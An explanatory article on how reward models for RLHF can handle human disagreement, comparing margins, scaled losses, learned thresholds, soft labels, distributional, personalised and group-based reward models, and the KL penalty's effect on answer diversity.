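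Real labels from several annotators on the same pair would have made another good comparison, and one of the training datasets, the Reddit summaries, already had them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this dataset in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, keeping the five annotators who had contributed the most labels. At least one annotator disagreed with the others on 49% of the pairs in their sample, and at least 30% of annotators departed from the majority on 27% of the pairs. Padmakumar's team could have calculated margins from labels like these, trained a second model on the summaries and measured how much worse the synthetic version performed.

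The paper also doesn't state that the 100 familiar test pairs were held out of training. If they weren't, the reward models were trained on their preference labels, which would help explain why the baseline's correlation was higher on familiar datasets (0.734) than on unfamiliar ones (0.377). The results on unfamiliar datasets are therefore safer evidence, but they come from only 50 pairs.

Beyond the Binary did not train a language model on the new rewards, so it is unclear whether a rise in correlation from 0.57 to 0.63 would noticeably change a chatbot's answers. A direct test would be to train one language model with each reward model and have a varied group of people compare the answers.

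Padmakumar and colleagues describe the method as a first step, with questions still open about using a language model in place of people and how to treat minority views.

### What has followed since 2024

There is no sign of a longer version or a replication. The ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning publications, lists the work by Padmakumar and colleagues only as a workshop paper. As of July 2026, nobody had linked a model, dataset or demonstration to it on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them.

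Dong and colleagues cite the paper for the claim that people may judge less consistently when two outputs barely differ. The 150-pair test can't support this, because measuring consistency requires asking the same person about the same pair more than once.

A proper repeat would now be much easier. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* uses four public datasets with several annotations for each comparison: about 8,000 pairs from MultiPref, 9,000 from HelpSteer2, 20,000 from HelpSteer3 and 40,000 from PersonalLLM. PersonalLLM is less useful here because its "users" are eight existing reward models. A researcher could use the other three to replace the annotators' guesses with shares of actual human choices, on thousands of pairs instead of 150.

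## Choosing between the margin and other ways to handle disagreement

Padmakumar and colleagues designed their margin for data with one binary label per pair. Many developers have more information, such as graded preferences, labels from several people for each pair, or a record of who gave each label. Each of these supports a more direct method than the margin, and the best choice also depends on what the reward model is for.

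| What the data contain | What the developer wants | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| One binary label per pair | Predicted vote shares | The ordinary loss, or soft labels that blend in a language model's estimate |
| One graded preference per pair | Better ranking of answers | A scaled loss or learned thresholds |
| Several labels per pair | Predicted vote shares | Soft labels |
| Several ratings per answer | A warning when people are likely to divide | A distributional reward model |
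| Several comparisons from each known person | Answers suited to each user | A personalised reward model |
| Each annotator's group | Protection for a minority group | One reward model per group |

### Graded preferences

The margin began with graded labels. Meta's annotators for Llama 2 marked each chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better, and Meta turned these grades into margins. It tried two sets of margins on its helpfulness reward model and measured how often the model gave the annotator's choice the higher score:

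| Margins, from strongest grade to weakest | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The smaller set of margins has the same range as Padmakumar and colleagues' margin, and it gained half a point overall. The larger set did best on clearly separated pairs but fell slightly below the ordinary loss on the closest ones. Margins, especially the larger set, also pushed the scores towards two extremes. Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to this shift. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit had shrunk as the data grew.

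These results are weak evidence about margins based on votes, because how strongly one person prefers a response is different from how many people agree. If ten people all find A slightly better, Llama 2's smaller set of margins gives each label a margin of 1/3, while the 10–0 vote gives a margin of 1. If six people find A significantly better and four find B significantly better, the grades give every label a margin of 1, while the 6–4 vote gives 0.2.

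Grades can also scale the loss. In this version, the strength w multiplies the whole expression instead of entering the sigmoid:

loss = −w log σ(Δ)

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) compared the three losses on 6,766 training pairs graded 1, 2 or 3. On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with one answer designated as better, the ordinary loss and the margin both scored 91.5, and the scaled loss scored 92.7. When training started from a model that already predicted helpfulness ratings, the scores were 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7, in the same order. But the team had removed pairs on which annotators differed widely or whose average grade rounded to zero, so the comparison doesn't show how the losses treat contested pairs. The differences also nearly vanished when the team trained a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.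 On the chat benchmark Arena Hard, the three versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, each with an uncertainty of about 3 points.

Scaling has an advantage over the margin for predicting p*. If all the labels on a group of similar pairs have the same weight, the weight multiplies their average loss without moving its minimum from σ(Δ) = p. A developer could therefore weight pairs by agreement among synthetic votes, which would reduce the influence of contested pairs without exaggerating majorities. Evenly split pairs need a weight above 0, or they will drop out of training.

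Weighting each vote by the annotator's own grade makes the model's prediction reflect how strongly people prefer A or B, as well as how many do, provided that "much better" means the same thing to each of them. Suppose six people slightly prefer A, with weight 1, and four much prefer B, with weight 3. The loss is lowest when the predicted share for A is 6/(6 + 12), or one third, even though 60% of the people prefer A.

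### Do learned thresholds work better?

Margins and weights both require someone to decide how much stronger "much better" is than "slightly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the range of possible reward gaps Δ into seven intervals, one for each grade from "much worse" through "equal" to "much better", and learns the boundaries together with the scores during training. If ζ is the upper boundary of a grade's interval, the probability of that grade or a lower one is σ(ζ − Δ).

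They compared this method with three fixed ones on two datasets and three base models. These are the average RewardBench scores, using the version that makes the boundaries symmetric around zero:

| Data and base model | Margin | Scaled loss | Soft labels | Learned thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
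| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 |

Learned thresholds have the highest average over the six rows, and the margin never comes first. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, the margin beats learned thresholds in two of the six settings.

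Chance may explain many of these differences, because the team used a single random seed. In a separate experiment, they shifted training labels up or down by one grade. The Llama model scored 84.3 with clean labels, 80.8 with three quarters of the labels shifted and 84.6 with all of them shifted. Since damaging more labels should not improve a model, a gap of three or four points between methods is weak evidence that one is better.

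The soft labels in this comparison also came from grades, each converted to a fixed probability, such as 0.95 for the strongest and 0.65 for the weakest. The poor average of these soft labels is therefore not evidence against soft labels based on how several people voted.

Predicting the strength of a preference is harder than picking the winner. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, learned thresholds came within one grade of the human label 72.5% of the time. When Afsharrad and colleagues fitted thresholds to the other models after training, the scores were 48.7% for the margin, 47.8% for soft labels and 37.1% for the scaled loss. Guessing "equal" every time would probably beat all three, because it is within one grade of both "equal" and "slightly better", and those grades cover about 55% of pairs by Wang and colleagues' label counts for this dataset.

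The model trained with learned thresholds also made less extreme mistakes on RewardBench than the one trained with the ordinary loss. When it preferred the wrong answer, the average gap between the two answers' scores was 0.50, compared with 3.83 for the ordinary loss. Some of that reduction may be because the method penalizes large thresholds, which also keeps the rewards small.

### Several labels on each pair

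If seven of ten annotators prefer A, a developer can train on a soft label of 0.7, which gives the same average loss as using the ten labels separately. This loss is lowest when the model predicts exactly 0.70, whereas the margin loss would be lowest at 0.74 even with perfect votes. Soft labels are the simplest choice for anyone who has several labels per pair and wants to predict p*.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* compared soft labels with majority labels, using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters trained on MultiPref. On the human-preference part of PPE, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities was 0.236 with soft labels and 0.295 with majority labels. Always predicting 50% would give 0.25. Majority labels did better on RewardBench (75.9% accuracy against 71.7%), perhaps because its pairs are meant to have a clear winner. With HelpSteer3 as the training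 data instead, soft labels did better on both benchmarks.

Soft labels can also use synthetic votes, for example by giving the human label three quarters of the weight and the language model's estimated share one quarter. If 70% of people prefer A and the estimate is also 70%, the best prediction is 0.70. If all ten synthetic votes go to A, the best prediction rises to 0.78, compared with 0.81 under the original margin. If all ten go to B, it falls to 0.53, which still favors A but is further from the true 0.70 than the margin's 0.81. These are only calculations, but they suggest the blend is worth testing against the margin.

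### Finding the pairs that divide people

Some developers want to know which pairs are contested so they can collect more labels or treat those pairs differently. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if annotators chose different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

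In small samples that the team checked by hand, answer length was the most common cause of disagreement, contributing to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. For example, when asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. Formatting contributed to 20% of the MultiPref cases and 32% of the HelpSteer2 cases, unclear prompts to 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers to 14% and 24%. A single case could have several causes.

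Like the Bradley-Terry models, reward models trained on ratings tended to score one answer clearly above the other even when annotators disagreed about which was better. One trained on average helpfulness ratings put the two answers 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.34 apart when they strongly preferred different answers. When most annotators called a tie, the gap was 0.86.

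Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a small gap could identify contested pairs. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random agreed one, so guessing scores 0.5. Their Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.438 and 0.489, slightly worse than guessing.

Distributional reward models did better. One kind predicts a mean and a variance for each answer's reward, and is trained to match the shares of annotators who reported a tie, a slight preference or a strong preference between two answers. It reached 0.615 on MultiPref and picked winners as accurately as a model trained with the ordinary loss. Another kind predicts how many annotators would give an answer each rating from 1 to 5, and treats an answer as divisive if both 1s and 5s are likely. It reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2, but its accuracy was 65.9%, compared with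 68.3% for a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels.

An AUROC of 0.648 is still weak. If the detector's scores follow two normal distributions of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 20% of agreed pairs would catch only about 38% of contested ones. The highest scores may be more useful. The team inspected the 50 WildBench prompts that the rating model scored as most divisive. In 21 of them, one model complied and another refused, and in 8 the task was unclear. That makes the method better suited to choosing pairs for human review than to filtering a dataset automatically.

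### What a predicted variance means

When a model learns variances from comparisons alone, the data also cannot determine how large the overall spread is. With normally distributed rewards, the probability that people prefer A to B depends on the difference between the two means divided by the combined spread, so doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predictions unchanged.

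*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that two coarse quality labels per answer solve this. Suppose "acceptable" means a reward of at least 0 and "good" means a reward of at least 1. If 84% of people call an answer acceptable and 50% call it good, its mean reward is 1 and the standard deviation is 1. If only 69% call it acceptable and 50% call it good, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

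In the experiments, however, the quality labels came from other reward models and from language-model judges. The labels raised the MultiPref model's accuracy on RewardBench from 73.2% to as much as 82.1%. But part of that gain may come from the extra quality judgments, and a variance learned this way doesn't necessarily reflect disagreement between people.

A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it cannot represent two opposed groups of annotators. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with a small network that gradually turns random noise into a reward. Running the network 32 times gives 32 rewards, which can cluster around several values. On HelpSteer2, where 24% of answers received both low and high helpfulness ratings, the network's distributions were closer to the human ratings than a single distribution for the whole dataset was. For correctness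 ratings, they were closer on only one of three measures.

The network produced several peaks for 63% of the answers with both low and high ratings, but also for 38% of answers whose ratings were at most one point apart. Several peaks therefore suggest that an answer divides people, but don't prove it.

### Known individuals and groups

All these methods pool annotators' labels without tracking who gave each one, so a minority with consistent tastes can be outvoted on every prompt. Preventing that usually requires knowing which annotator gave which label.

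A personalised reward model takes information about the user as an extra input. In variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues proposed in 2024, a network condenses a few of the user's past comparisons into a list of numbers, which the reward model uses when it scores an answer. Majority and minority users can then get different answers to the same prompt. The method needs several comparisons from each person, which PRISM has but most large datasets lack. Personalisation also doesn't help when everyone will read the same text, such as a public notice.

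For shared outputs, a developer can train one reward model per group and choose the answer whose lowest group score is highest. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, works this way. Suppose answer A scores 1 for a group with 80% of users and 0 for the other 20%, while B scores 0.6 for both. A's average is 0.8 and B's is 0.6, but the worst-off group does better with B. However, comparisons within a group determine only the differences between its scores. Adding 100 to every score for one group would fit its labels equally well, but that group would then never count as worst off. Someone must therefore decide which scores are equally bad for different groups. A very small group with extreme tastes could also determine which answer is chosen.

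Some social choice rules compare rankings, which avoids putting different groups' scores on one scale. A developer could choose the answer that beats every other by majority vote, but a permanent minority would still lose every time. The collection of reward functions that Halpern et al. propose allows a proportional rule instead. If 40% of the functions prefer answer B, picking one function at random for each prompt selects B 40% of the time. Training such a collection requires several labels per pair but no record of who gave them.

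### Why accurate scores can still produce one-sided answers

Even when a reward model predicts p* perfectly, RLHF favours the majority's answer, and a penalty in the training objective determines how strongly. RLHF usually maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from where they started. At the optimum, the odds of giving A instead of B are:

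odds = starting odds × exp(Δ/β)

If 60% of users prefer A, the correct reward gap is 0.41. If the model starts out equally likely to give either response, training with β = 1 leads it to give A 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1, so it gives A about 98% of the time. The margin's exaggeration has a much smaller effect, since raising the gap to 0.45 only increases this to 99%. Wang and colleagues used a far weaker penalty, with β between 0.005 and 0.01, for RLHF on HelpSteer2-Preference prompts. Training may stop well short of the optimum, but it still moves the model toward giving A more often.

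Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, trace this loss of variety to the KL penalty. The penalty combines two terms. One rewards the model for spreading its probability over many answers, and the other keeps it close to answers that the starting model found likely. Their remedy gives the terms separate weights. If α is the weight on spreading out and β the weight on staying close, the odds become:

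odds = (starting odds)^(β/α) × exp(Δ/α)

If both answers start with equal odds and α = 1, the model reproduces the 60–40 split for any value of β. In their experiments, models trained this way represented a wider range of views and gave more varied answers. However, a larger α also makes poor answers more likely, because it flattens all the probabilities.

Matching the population's split can also satisfy fewer people than always giving the more popular answer. If 60% of users want A and 40% want B, always giving A satisfies 60%. Giving each user A or B at random in those proportions satisfies only 52%, because 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. To do better than 60%, the chatbot has to offer both answers, ask the user which kind they want, or use what it has learned about their preferences.
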